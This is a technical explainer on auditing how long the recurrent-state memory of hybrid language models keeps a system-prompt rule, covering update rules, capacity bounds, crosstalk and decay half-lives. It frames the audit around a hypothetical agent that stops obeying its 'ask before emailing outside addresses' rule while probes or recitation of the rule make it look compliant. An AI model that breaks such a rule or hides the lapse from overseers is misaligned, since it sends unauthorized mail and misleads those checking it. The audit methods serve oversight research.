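# How to audit what a fixed-size recurrent memory keeps of instructions and goals over long contexts

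## What a fixed-size recurrent memory is and what an audit of it asks

A fixed-size recurrent memory is a matrix of numbers in which a layer of a language model accumulates information from the text it has read. The matrix stays the same size however long the text becomes. Many language models of 2025 and 2026 use such matrices in most of the layers that carry information from earlier text to later text, instead of attention, an older mechanism that stores a separate entry for every word or part of a word. Long inputs then take much less computation and memory, which matters most for agents. These are models that work through a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results, and they can take in hundreds of thousands of words in one session.

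An agent usually reads its instructions first. By the time it sends an email or deletes a file, the matrix has taken in a great deal of other text, all stored in the same set of numbers. An audit tries to establish whether the memory still holds a particular instruction, goal or piece of text planted by an outsider, and whether it still changes what the agent does.

### One entry per token, or one matrix

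A language model reads text as tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that the model's layers revise one after another. An attention layer computes three more vectors from each token's vector: a key, a value and a query. The key determines where the layer stores something, the value is what it stores, and the query determines what it looks up. The layer appends each new key and value to a list called the KV cache. To produce its output for the current token, it multiplies that token's query with every key in the cache, which gives one score per earlier token. The softmax function then exaggerates the differences between the scores and scales them to sum to one. The output is the average of the values, weighted by the scaled scores. One token can take nearly all the weight, so the layer can retrieve a single entry from far back almost exactly.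 However, the cache grows by one entry per token, and so does the number of keys the layer has to search.

Linear attention leaves out the softmax. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, show what follows. Put the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K and the values as the columns of V. Without softmax, the output for a query q is V(Kᵀq), which equals (VKᵀ)q. The product VKᵀ is a sum with one term per token, and a running sum needs no list of its terms. The layer can therefore hold one matrix S, the recurrent state, and do two things with it at each token t:

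Write: Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

Read: oₜ = Sₜqₜ

The term vkᵀ is an outer product, a table whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of v times the j-th number of k. It represents one association. Irie and Gershman conclude that without softmax, even an endlessly growing cache is no more powerful than the fixed matrix, so the cache's advantage comes from softmax's sharp selection among its entries.

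Two associations can be stored in the same numbers, as a small example shows. The first key is (0.6, 0.8), with value (5, 10), and the second key is (0.8, −0.6), with value (10, −5). Both keys have length one, and they are at right angles. The first outer product has rows (3, 4) and (6, 8), and the second has rows (8, −6) and (−4, 3). Their sum S has rows (11, −2) and (2, 11), so each entry of S combines a number from each product. S times the first key still gives exactly (5, 10), and S times the second gives exactly (10, −5). Reading with the first key returns the first value times k₁·k₁, which is 1, plus the second value times k₂·k₁, which is 0.

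Reading with the query (1, 0), which overlaps both keys, returns (11, 2), the sum of 0.6 times the first value and 0.8 times the second. When two stored keys overlap, reading with either one also returns a blend of values, an error called crosstalk. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a walkthrough from the developers of a program that serves language models, points out that keys of d numbers allow at most d mutually perpendicular directions, so some crosstalk is unavoidable in a long text.

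A real instruction is written to the state as many associations, so there is no single slot labelled with the rule. Each layer runs many of these memories, called heads, in parallel, and every head writes one association per token. In a model with 1,728 recurrent heads, a thirty-token rule produces about 52,000 writes, each of a vector that earlier layers have already transformed.

### The update rules in current use

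If updates are only added to the matrix, nothing is removed from it. SGLang's example is a text that first says a man is in Beijing and later says he has moved to Shanghai. If both sentences produce the same key, the readout will probably mix the two cities. Current models use two remedies, often together.

The first is a decay gate, a factor α between 0 and 1 that shrinks the whole state before each write:

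Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

Mamba-2 uses this rule. It comes from the literature on state-space models but, in this notation, has the same kind of matrix as linear attention. Mamba-2 computes a new α from each token. An earlier design, RetNet, uses a constant α, and Gated Linear Attention computes a separate factor for each dimension of the key. A single α shrinks all content by the same proportion, whether it is a rule from the system prompt or a stale search result.

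The delta rule, which the DeltaNet architecture introduced to these layers, erases selectively. The layer first reads what the state already returns for the current key, then writes only the difference between that and the new value:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

Here β is the write strength. Suppose, in the example above, that a new value (1, 2) arrives at the first key. Plain addition would make the readout (6, 12). The delta rule with β = 1 replaces the old value and makes it (1, 2), while β = 0.5 makes it (3, 6), halfway between old and new. The second key still reads out (10, −5) because it is perpendicular to the first. If the keys had overlapped, the write would also have erased part of the second association. The rule is also a single step of gradient descent on the squared error between Sk and v, so the layer is in effect training a tiny linear model on the text as it processes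 it.

Multiplying out the delta rule and adding the decay gate gives the gated delta rule of Gated DeltaNet:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. The Qwen Team at Alibaba, in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), describe how their models compute the gates. The write strength β is a squashed linear function of the current token's vector, and α depends on that vector too, together with a learned constant. Before any of this, a short convolution mixes each key with those of the few tokens before it, and the layer scales the key to length one. So the wording of an instruction helps to set how strongly it enters the state, while the wording of everything afterwards sets how much of it stays. (The Qwen Team store the matrix with rows and columns swapped. Anyone who loads a state from their code has to transpose it before applying the formulas here.)

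Kimi Delta Attention, from the Chinese company Moonshot, replaces the single decay factor with a vector of them, one per dimension of the key:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁Diag(αₜ)(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

Diag(α) is the matrix with those factors on its diagonal. The write strength is still one number per head. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) notes that the rule reduces to Gated DeltaNet when all the factors are equal, and that separate factors let a layer preserve some dimensions while others fade quickly. An auditor may therefore find that two instructions written at the same moment fade at different speeds, depending on which dimensions their keys occupy.

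The update rules keep changing, so an audit has to start from the formula of the model at hand. *Gated Slot Attention-2* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026) sets out the recent rules in a common notation. Gated DeltaNet-2 gives erasing and writing separate gates, so β no longer controls both. Mamba-3 writes a weighted mixture of the current token's association and the previous one's. The paper's own design uses two matrices in sequence with a nonlinear function between them, so the simple readout Sq no longer holds.

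### From correlation matrices to linear attention

The arithmetic these memories use is decades old. In 1972 Teuvo Kohonen described the correlation matrix memory, which writes by outer product and reads by multiplying the matrix by a cue. James Anderson published a closely related model of memory in networks of neurons the same year. Irie and Gershman trace forerunners to Steinbuch and Piske in 1963 and Willshaw and colleagues in 1969. They trace the delta rule to Widrow and Hoff, who used it in 1960 to train a network's weights.

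In the 1980s von der Malsburg, and later Hinton and Plaut, proposed networks with "fast weights", connections that change quickly while the rest stay nearly fixed. Neither proposal had a way to learn what the quick changes should be. Jürgen Schmidhuber supplied one in the early 1990s by training one network to generate the weight changes of another, and the simplest version of that system is the additive rule above. In 2020 Katharopoulos and colleagues derived nearly the same equations by simplifying attention. Schlag and colleagues made the connection explicit in 2021 and brought in the delta rule because the additive rule performed much worse than ordinary attention.

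This history gives an auditor about fifty years of theory on how much such a matrix can hold. But much of that theory assumes random patterns, and the keys of a trained language model are far from random.

### Hybrid models and the size of their states

Models built only from recurrent layers tend to do worse at recalling details from their input, so most designs are hybrids that keep some attention layers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models, each with either 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters, to see how many attention layers a hybrid needs. As the share of attention layers rose, recall improved markedly, while general language scores hardly changed. They recommend three to six recurrent layers for each attention layer.

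The Qwen Team chose three recurrent layers for every attention layer. They kept some attention because no fixed-size state can exactly reproduce its retrieval of individual tokens. In their comparison of three 25-billion-parameter models, the Gated DeltaNet hybrid averaged 53.8% over nine benchmarks, against 49.9% for a model with attention in every layer. This is good evidence for the design in general, but the benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code. None of them measures whether a model still follows an instruction from the start of a long context when it reaches the end.

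Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which came out of this work in August 2026, has 48 layers, of which 36 are recurrent. Each recurrent layer has 48 heads, and each head keeps a state of 128 by 128 numbers at 4 bytes each. The recurrent state therefore takes 36 × 48 × 128 × 128 × 4 bytes, or 113.2 MB, per request, whether the model has read ten tokens or a million. In *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories*, an NVIDIA study of how to serve such models faster, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate that the same model's attention layers fill that much space after about 4,500 tokens. At a million tokens, the attention cache would take about 25 GB, more than two hundred times the size of the recurrent state.

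The table gives Ma and colleagues' figures for five hybrids and adds Moonshot's much larger Kimi K3. The sizes for Kimi K3 come from SGLang, and its layer count comes from the Hugging Face model card, *Kimi K3*.

| Model | Recurrent layers | Attention layers | Recurrent state per request | Attention cache per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Linear | 20 Kimi Delta Attention | 7 | 41.9 MB | 8.1 KB |
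| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 23 Mamba-2 | 6 | 48.2 MB | 6.1 KB |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 36 Gated DeltaNet | 12 | 113.2 MB | 25.3 KB |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 34 Kimi Delta Attention | 11 | 142.6 MB | 11.6 KB |
| Nemotron-3.5-Super | 40 Mamba-2 | 8 | 167.8 MB | 8.2 KB |
| Kimi K3 | 69 Kimi Delta Attention | 24 | 434 MB | about 27 KB |

Servers usually split Kimi K3 across eight processors. AMD (2026) puts the recurrent state at 0.054 GB on each, compared with 14.5 GB for the attention cache of a million-token request, even when that cache is stored in a compact 8-bit format.

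The state's size in bytes overstates how much it holds about a given text. Ma and colleagues found that in the median Gated DeltaNet head of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a single direction accounts for 85% of the state's energy (the sum of its squared entries). This component forms whatever the prompt, even on random tokens, and replacing it with its average over other prompts barely changed the model's predictions. The head's information about the prompt is in the remainder, where six directions typically hold 90% of the energy. An auditor who compares raw states from two contexts is therefore mostly comparing the part that carries no information about either.

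The latest releases keep the recurrent layers and change the attention layers. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November 2026, keeps all 69 recurrent layers but replaces the 24 attention layers with sparse attention, in which a learned selector picks up to 2,048 earlier tokens for each query. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash also select 2,048. In these models an instruction from the start of the context stays in the cache, but an attention layer may not read it at a given step. The Next Web (2026) reported in August that Alibaba planned to build Qwen4 on the Qwen3.8-Flash-Next architecture, so the pattern looks likely to last. But not every leading open model has a recurrent state to audit. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) lists GLM 5.2, DeepSeek V4 and MiniMax M3 among the leading open models that rely on sparse attention.

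Because the memory has a fixed size, each token overwrites the state in place, and earlier states are lost unless someone copied them. Serving programs already save some copies so that prompts with the same opening can reuse earlier computation. According to SemiAnalysis, the serving program vLLM saves Kimi K3's state every 32,000 tokens and at the ends of prompts. These copies would also work well for an audit.

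### Three senses of "retained"

Suppose a company's agent must ask the user before emailing anyone outside the company. This rule is at the start of its context, in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's request. The agent then reads 200,000 tokens of documents and tool output. There are three different answers to whether it has retained the rule, and each needs a different test.

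The rule is *readable* if a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal numbers, can tell from the recurrent state whether the context opened with the rule. The rule is *retrievable* if the model states it correctly when someone asks what it should do about outside email. The rule is *in force* if the agent stops and asks when the task calls for an email to an outside supplier.

The read equation explains how a model can hold a rule in its state, and even recite it, without following it. A head returns Sq, which depends on both the query q and the state S. A probe can pick up the rule along a direction in S that none of the model's queries read, in which case the rule does nothing. A direct question about the email policy may generate queries close to the keys under which the rule was stored, while a half-finished purchase order, with a supplier's address in the last tool result,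 may generate quite different ones. The model could then recite the rule on request and break it a minute later with the same state in memory.

An agent may also act as a rule requires without having retained the rule. For example, it may ask before sending because its training made it cautious, not because of the system prompt. To show that the rule is in force, a tester has to run the same context without it and find that the behaviour changes. In a hybrid model, that result still doesn't show whether the recurrent state or the attention cache carried the rule.

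An instruction can influence a model's output without being followed. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, 2025) proposes a measure of influence called Effective Remembrance. It is the distance between a model's next-token probabilities when it reads a full text and when it reads the same text without the first t tokens. A distance of zero means that the removed tokens make no difference. For a 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model at four times its training length, the distance was large even when only the earliest tokens were removed. This was a symptom of failure, since the model's predictions got worse beyond its training length, and the paper links that decline to an excessive dependence on the start of the text. A system prompt could therefore score high on Effective Remembrance even if the agent ignored every rule in it.

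Someone who oversees an agent needs the third sense, because the harm comes from the email the agent sends. A positive probe is easy to obtain and could reassure the overseer while the agent breaks the rule. Asking the agent to repeat its instructions has a further drawback, because the model writes both the question and the answer into the state, which refreshes the rule and so changes what the check was meant to measure. Force is also hard to test, since a rule about outside email affects behavior only when an outside email comes up, and a long session may pass without one. The other two senses still help explain why a rule has lapsed. If a probe finds the rule in the state and the agent breaks it anyway, the model is failing to read it from the state properly. If no probe can find it, more likely later text has erased it or the model never stored it properly.

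## Estimating how many associations the state can hold

Before running any test, an auditor can use the matrix size in the model's configuration file to estimate how many associations the state could hold. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as successful retrieval, so a capacity figure means little without that criterion. For one head with a 128 by 128 matrix, the rules in the literature give anything from about 128 associations to more than a thousand, because the rules use slightly different criteria.

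### Crosstalk between random keys

Suppose a layer has stored N associations by plain addition, and every key has length one. Reading the state with the key of association i gives

S kᵢ = vᵢ + Σ (kⱼ·kᵢ) vⱼ, summed over all j other than i.

The first term is the wanted value, and the sum is the crosstalk.

If the keys are unit vectors pointing in random directions, the average crosstalk can be estimated from d perpendicular directions, one of which is kᵢ. The squared components of any other key along these directions add up to one and are equal on average, so its squared overlap with kᵢ averages 1/d. If the values are also random, the unwanted terms point in unrelated directions and their squared lengths add. The squared length of the crosstalk is then about N/d times that of the wanted value. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025) derive this ratio for Gaussian keys and values in *Understanding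 Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, and conclude that reliable recall needs a key dimension of at least the order of N. With the exponential weighting of ordinary attention, the same calculation gives a required dimension that grows only with the square of log N.

At d = 128, the crosstalk is half as long as the wanted value with 32 associations, equally long with 128, and twice as long with 512.

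### Ranking the right value first

A readout with as much noise as signal can still be useful, because the model often only has to pick the right item from a finite set, such as the next token. The crosstalk is spread over all d dimensions of the value vector, while each candidate's score depends on a single direction. If n associations produce a total squared crosstalk of n/d, only about n/d² of it falls along a given wrong candidate, so that candidate's score is typically about √n/d. With 128 associations at d = 128, that is 0.09, while the right candidate scores about 1.

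Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) turned this observation into an exact limit in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*. They pair each of n random Gaussian keys with its own random Gaussian target, and ask whether a single d by d matrix, chosen with knowledge of all the data, can rank the right target above the other n − 1 for every key. They prove that as n and d grow, such a matrix almost certainly exists if d² is more than 2n ln n by any fixed proportion, and almost certainly doesn't if d² is less than that by any fixed proportion (ln is the natural logarithm).

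The logarithm appears because the right target has to score higher than every wrong one, and the highest wrong score tends to grow with the number of targets. The largest of n independent Gaussian numbers is about √(2 ln n) times their typical size, so the highest wrong score is about (√n/d) × √(2 ln n). Setting this equal to 1, the right target's score, gives d² = 2n ln n.

The proof has two parts. Above the threshold, Barnfield and colleagues store all the associations by outer products in most of the d coordinates and reserve a small block of coordinates to repair the few associations with thin margins. Below the threshold, they write each requirement that one target score higher than another as a linear inequality on the matrix, then find positive weights that make the inequalities sum to 0 > 0, which shows that no matrix can satisfy them all. *Factual recall in linear associative memories*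 (2026) independently derived the same constant with a statistical-physics calculation on a simplified problem.

A linear-attention layer writes each token to its matrix as the token arrives, so the matrix cannot be optimized over all the pairs at once. For plain outer-product storage, Barnfield and colleagues prove that d² above 8n ln n is enough to recall every pair. The margin between the right target and one particular wrong one is about 1 plus Gaussian noise with variance 2n/d², so it is negative with a probability of about exp(−d²/4n). There are roughly n² such comparisons, so the chance that at least one fails is at most about n² × exp(−d²/4n), which vanishes once d² exceeds 8n ln n.

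Between the constants 2 and 8, plain storage still ranks the right target first for almost every key, but it misses a few. This range is difficult for an auditor because average recall looks excellent, yet nothing in the formula implies that the missed associations are unimportant.

If the right target only has to rank near the top, capacity grows in proportion to d², with no logarithmic factor. Barnfield and colleagues require the right target's score to exceed the average score of its strongest competitors, for example the top tenth, which guarantees that the target ranks in the top tenth itself. The guarantee covers all but a vanishing share of the keys. For d = 128, their limiting formula gives about 4,000 associations if the target must be in the top tenth, and about 2,000 if it must be in the top hundredth. This standard may suit a layer in the middle of a network, since later layers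 can refine a shortlist. It is too weak for recalling an exact email address, because the top tenth of 4,000 associations still contains 400 candidates.

### One matrix under four rules

The table applies these results to one head with d = 128, which holds 16,384 numbers. It also includes a rule, described in the next part, that Lindqvist and Orvieto measured on trained layers.

| Rule | What counts as success | Candidates | Associations at d = 128 |
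|---|---|---|---|
| N = d | Crosstalk is no longer than the wanted value | None | 128 |
| d² = 8n ln n, plain storage | Every key ranks its target first | The n stored targets | about 350 |
| One per 36 numbers, measured | Number of correct answers when the context holds more pairs than that | Values from a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens | about 455 |
| d² = 2n ln n, best possible matrix | Every key ranks its target first | The n stored targets | about 1,160 |

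The measured figure falls between the two theoretical figures for ranking, but it doesn't test either because the conditions differ. The theorems require every association to be recalled correctly, while the measurement counts the associations that succeed even when others fail. In the theorems, the right target competes only with the other stored targets. The trained layer has a harder task because it has to choose from a far larger vocabulary, most of which never appeared in the context. However, it benefits from training, which can adjust its keys and values, while the theorems assume these are random.

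The theoretical figures are also imprecise, because both constants hold in the limit of very large matrices and convergence to that limit is slow. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture that the threshold for the best possible matrix is closer to d² = n(2 ln n − 3 ln ln n), with smaller terms still missing. When they trained matrices of seven sizes, the transitions followed this formula well, with a fitted coefficient of −2.97, close to the conjectured −3. At d = 128, the corrected formula gives about 1,830 associations, compared with about 1,160 from the uncorrected one. The true limit at this size is probably above 1,160, but nobody has proved its value.

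### What trained layers recall

*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) measured capacity with multi-query associative recall, a standard synthetic task. The context lists random key-value pairs, in which each key and each value is one token. Some keys then reappear, and the model must produce the matching values. Because the pairs are new in every example, the model cannot have memorised them in training.

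The number of pairs the layers recalled grew in proportion to S, the number of entries in the state, and was about S/32 with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens and about S/36 with 32,768. With state size held fixed in each comparison, recall mostly stayed close to this rule as the model's width varied from 32 to 512, its parameter count from 0.27 million to 4.4 million, and its number of heads from 1 to 16. The largest deviations from it came from narrow models with the largest state and from some lopsided head shapes.

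In these runs the context held S/16 pairs, so a layer that followed the rule answered about half of the questions correctly. Accuracy declined smoothly as the load rose. Each new association makes all the others a little harder to read, but the state never becomes full and rejects further writes.

Lindqvist and Orvieto then tested the S/36 rule at a realistic size. The rule implied that one layer of their language models, with a state of about 130,000 numbers, could recall roughly 3,600 pairs. They trained single layers on contexts of 16,000 tokens containing 4,096 pairs. A DeltaNet layer recalled 3,442 of them (84%), and a layer with plain additive updates recalled 3,018 (74%). This is strong evidence that a fixed-size state can hold thousands of exact associations over a long context. However, these layers were trained only on this recall task, and ordinary language-model training leaves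 much of this capacity unused.

Nearly the same rule, about S/30, held when layers had to copy random tokens in order, but the architecture mattered more in this task. Plain linear attention copied 3,743 of 4,096 tokens correctly and Gated DeltaNet copied 3,605, but Kimi Delta Attention copied only 1,988 because many of its channels had not learned to keep old content. In the smaller models, the three delta-rule designs copied the last 16 tokens 1.41 times as accurately as the first 16. A system prompt comes first, so accuracy averaged over all positions will probably overstate how well a model of this kind retains it.

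In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) explain why vocabulary size matters. They examined small Mamba models that had learned the recall task and found a simple mechanism. A short convolution joins each token to the one before it. The layer compresses both with nearly random projections, which keep different tokens nearly perpendicular, and adds their outer product to the state. When Koren and colleagues projected a trained state back into the full vocabulary space, they recovered the table of stored pairs.

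From this mechanism they derive the probability that a single question gets the right answer:

p ≈ Φ(√(ND/(aF + N)) − √(2 ln V))

The state has N × D numbers, F is the number of stored facts, V is the vocabulary size, and Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. The first square root measures how far the right answer stands out from the crosstalk. The second is the extreme-value penalty from the theorem above, but with the whole vocabulary counted as competing answers. The constant a is about 5/4 for simplified linear models on the multi-query task, and about half that value fits the full nonlinear Mamba.

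With N = D = 128, V = 32,768 and a = 5/8, the formula gives a 50% chance of a correct answer at about 1,060 stored facts. This is close to what Lindqvist and Orvieto observed, which, scaled to the same size, was correct recall of about half of 1,024 pairs. To reach 90%, the load has to fall to about 560 facts, and to reach 99%, to about 350, a third of the load at 50%. The 99% figure is the relevant one for someone who needs one particular rule to survive.

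Koren and colleagues also prove that the number of bits in any recurrent model's state must grow at least in proportion to F log V. This is essentially a counting argument, since identifying one of V values takes log V bits. Trained layers are far from running out of bits. At one association per 36 numbers, with 16 bits per number, the layer uses 576 bits to recall a token that 15 bits would identify. Interference in the readout limits recall, so storing the state in a more precise number format would do little to improve it.

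In stacks of simplified layers, recall depended on the combined state size of all the layers. It is not known whether this holds in a language model, where the layers do different jobs. Koren and colleagues say it has yet to be shown that their laws transfer from synthetic tasks to language. Their best evidence that they do is qualitative. In pretrained Mamba-2 models of 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters, recall fell as the number of facts rose, and the model with the largest state kept the most.

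A failure to recall doesn't by itself show that the state was overloaded. In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, Boesch and Wee (2026) tested very small models whose states held 1,024 numbers, for which the S/32 rule gives a capacity of 32 pairs. A gated delta-rule layer with a short convolution recalled 98% of 32 pairs. Without the convolution, it recalled 52%, or 87% after they tuned its learning rate. When they gave models only four pairs, followed by distracting tokens and a question, accuracy was 2% even at the shortest length they tested, about what guessing would achieve.

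Boesch and Wee fixed this by changing only the training. When they gradually increased the distance between the pairs and the question, best-case accuracy rose to 100%. Only 7 of 10 training runs succeeded, though that was up from 1 of 10 without the gradual increase. The results are preliminary and the models are tiny, but one counterexample is enough to show that a model whose state has room for 32 associations can fail to recall 4 for reasons that more room would not fix.

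### When keys resemble each other

So far the keys have been random or have come from random tokens, but real text is full of exact and near repetition. An agent may read forty supplier emails with the same layout, each mentioning an address and a request. Their keys are unlikely to point in forty unrelated directions.

Whatever the keys are, if the values are unrelated, the squared crosstalk on association i, relative to the wanted value, is the sum of (kⱼ·kᵢ)² over all other keys. For random keys this comes to N/d. If every other key had a dot product of 0.3 with kᵢ, each term would be 0.09, and crosstalk would match the signal after about 11 associations. That number doesn't depend on the dimension of the matrix, so a larger matrix would help only if the model used the extra dimensions to reduce the overlap between its keys.

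*A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two sources of interference. The memory it analyzes passes each key through R random features before storing it. One part of the interference, about (N − 1)/R, shrinks as R grows. The other part is the sum of squared similarities between the stored keys, and increasing R does not remove it. With keys taken from image-recognition models, the two-part formula predicted retrieval quality, measured by cosine similarity (1 is perfect retrieval), with an average error of 0.004. Leaving out the similarity term raised the error to 0.29.

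One of their image models produced keys with 2,048 dimensions but effectively used only about 6.5 of them. Its similarity term was 1.66, so crosstalk exceeded the signal no matter how many features the memory had. Subtracting the average key from every key reduced the term to 0.05, which shows that most of the interference had come from a component that all the keys shared.

Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *TANSAR*, describe the same problem in text. Their keys come from a sentence encoder whose embeddings all share a component, which dominates the crosstalk unless they subtract the average embedding first. They also prove a limit for keys that are spread as well as possible. A memory that keeps the mean squared crosstalk below ε² can hold at most d(1 + ε²) associations, whatever produces the keys. When crosstalk equals the signal, ε² is 1 and the limit is 2d, or 256 associations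 at d = 128. Perfectly arranged keys would therefore only double the 128 associations that random keys allow, while badly arranged keys can reduce that number by much more than half.

Ghriss and Chakraborty (2026), in *Kernelized Linear Attention*, treat recall as a problem of packing points on a sphere. They use the Welch bound, a classical lower limit on the largest overlap between any two keys. When there are far more keys than dimensions, the bound approaches 1/√d, which is about 0.09 at d = 128. Good packings are also hard to find. Under the bound, fitting 100,000 keys with no overlap above 0.05 takes at least 399 dimensions, while random keys need about 18,400.

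Unlike a sentence encoder or an image model, a recurrent layer is trained to work with a matrix memory, so its training may push apart keys that need separating. It seems to do so only partly. Nazari and Rusch (2026), in *On State Reduction in Linear Attention*, show that the rank of a state, the number of independent directions it uses, can't exceed the rank of the keys or that of the values it has stored. They confirm earlier findings that trained states lie mostly in a few directions. In many pretrained models, they could delete about half of the key and query channels with only a modest loss in language modelling. An auditor who puts d = 128 into a capacity formula may therefore be using about twice the effective dimension. The loss on a single rule could still be large even when the average loss is modest.

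According to Nazari and Rusch, a small error in the query can also cause a large error in the output when the state has low rank, with most of its energy in one direction. They measure effective rank as the total energy divided by the energy in the strongest direction. In the median head of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, one direction accounts for 85% of the energy, so the effective rank is about 1.2 out of 128. By their inequality, a relative error in the query can grow at least tenfold in the worst case, when the query points along the state's weakest direction and the error along its strongest. How often real queries come close to that case is unknown.

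Multiplying one head's capacity by the number of heads can give a wrong estimate of total capacity, because heads can differ in rank. *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs* (2026), an analysis of the recurrent states in Qwen3-Next, found that the heads fall into groups by rank and that low-rank heads stay low-rank throughout generation.

Similar keys don't always hurt retrieval, because if their values are similar too, the crosstalk pulls the readout towards something close to the right answer. Zhang and colleagues found that the keys alone predicted retrieval poorly in such cases, with an average error of 0.11, and that including the similarities among the values cut the error to 0.004. Lindqvist and Orvieto found that trained layers copy natural text more accurately than random tokens. One likely reason is that text is more predictable, so each token takes less information to specify.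 In an agent's memory, ten emails that all lead to the same action may reinforce one another. But similarity can hurt when a rule has a single exception ("ask before writing to outside addresses, unless the address belongs to the auditor"), because two similar keys must then produce opposite results.

### From pairs to a rule in a system prompt

If the agent that must ask before emailing anyone outside the company runs on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, then after 200,000 tokens each head has made 200,000 writes to a matrix that could return about 455 random pairs. For a whole layer of 48 heads, the S/36 rule gives about 22,000 pairs, still far fewer than the number of tokens. If the 36 recurrent layers could pool their states as the simplified Mamba stacks do, the total would be about 790,000 pairs, well above the number of tokens. The capacity figures alone therefore can't settle whether the email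 instruction must compete for space or has plenty of room.

Part of the trouble is that a rule doesn't correspond to a fixed number of associations. The model can follow a thirty-token rule without recovering every token, because earlier layers may have condensed it into a few values that mean roughly "ask before sending outside email", and one of these could be enough. But a rule with a list of forty approved addresses has to survive nearly word for word, so the capacity rules measured for pairs and copying are a much better guide to it.

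In nearly all of these results, the theory also assumes that the layer reads with exactly the key under which it stored the value. An agent halfway through a purchase order doesn't provide such an exact cue. Lindqvist and Orvieto show how much the cue can matter in language models of about 340 million parameters. They replaced answers in documents and checked whether the models gave the replacements. A Kimi Delta Attention model did so in 14% of cases when asked the original question, and in 60% when the prompt instead ended with the four words that preceded the answer in the document. A model with ordinary attention rose from 16% to 74%, so sensitivity to the cue isn't limited to recurrent layers. Most of the replacements were available to both models, but the models usually didn't give them when asked the original question.

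A capacity estimate is most useful for ruling out explanations. If an agent breaks a rule after 2,000 tokens and one layer could hold about 22,000 pairs, lack of space is a poor explanation, and the auditor should check whether the model wrote the rule to the state properly and whether its queries retrieve the rule. If a user expects the agent to reproduce a 100,000-token log from the recurrent state of a single layer, the estimate is enough reason to reject that expectation. Between these extremes, the estimate can't be used to determine whether a particular rule survived.

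An auditor with access to the model's internals can improve on a general formula by measuring the crosstalk on the rule itself. The auditor records the keys that a head produces for the rule's tokens and for everything after them, then adds up the squared overlaps for each rule token. If a token's sum is far above N/d, the later text resembles the rule in that head's key space and interferes with it more than random text would. This sum is correct only for a layer that adds to its state and never removes anything. In a layer with decay gates or the delta rule, each write, including the rule's own, counts only to the extent that it has survived.

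## Predicting how fast a stored instruction fades or is overwritten

A layer with decay gates or the delta rule changes its whole state at every token, so only part of an early instruction reaches a later readout. The survival factor is the share of the original write that can still be read out after the decay and erasure in between. For a single head, an auditor can calculate it exactly from the update rule and the head's gates, write strengths and keys.

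### Deriving the survival factor

Under the gated delta rule,

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

the token at position s adds the term βₛvₛkₛᵀ to the state. At the next token the layer multiplies the whole state, this term included, by the new gate α and by the matrix (I − βkkᵀ) for the new key. It does the same at every token after that. By position t the original term has become

βₛvₛ × (αₛ₊₁ ⋯ αₜ) × kₛᵀ(I − βₛ₊₁kₛ₊₁kₛ₊₁ᵀ) ⋯ (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)

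The gates are plain numbers, so their product can stand in front. Mia and Amini (2026), in *Forget Faster, Think Shorter*, call this product R the gate share. Reading the state with the original key kₛ returns βₛvₛ multiplied by

survival factor = R × kₛᵀ(I − βₛ₊₁kₛ₊₁kₛ₊₁ᵀ) ⋯ (I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)kₛ

The value vₛ stays the same throughout, and only the vector to its right changes. Call that vector x. It starts out equal to kₛ, and each later token, with its own α, β and k, changes it as follows:

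x ← α(x − β(k·x)k)

The bracket removes a fraction β of x's component along the new key and leaves the rest unchanged. The gate then shrinks what remains. At the end, x·kₛ is the survival factor, and x·q gives the corresponding share for any other query q. Because β lies between 0 and 1 and the keys have length one, no step can make x longer. The gate share is therefore an upper bound on survival, as Mia and Amini point out, and erasure can only lower survival below that bound.

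This calculation needs little memory if it runs alongside the model. For the roughly 52,000 writes of a thirty-token rule in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the vectors take 27 MB. Saving every key of a 200,000-token context for later analysis would take almost 90 GB.

The simpler update rules drop one or both of the factors.

| Update rule | Survival factor | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain linear attention | 1 | Nothing, though crosstalk keeps growing |
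| Pure decay (Mamba-2) | R | The gates of later tokens |
| Pure delta rule (DeltaNet) | kₛᵀ(I − βkkᵀ) ⋯ (I − βkkᵀ)kₛ | Later keys that overlap with kₛ |
| Gated delta rule (Gated DeltaNet) | R times the line above | Both |
| Kimi Delta Attention | x·kₛ, with a separate gate for each dimension of x | Both |

Kimi Delta Attention gates each dimension of x separately before erasing, so the gates can't be factored out as a single product R.

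### Half-lives under decay

With a constant gate α, the gate share after n tokens is αⁿ, which falls to one half after ln 2/(−ln α) tokens. A gate of 0.99 halves a write in 69 tokens, 0.999 in about 690, and 0.9999 in about 6,900. The email agent reads 200,000 tokens after its rule, by which point a gate of 0.9999 leaves about two billionths of the original write. Keeping half would require an average gate of about 0.9999965.

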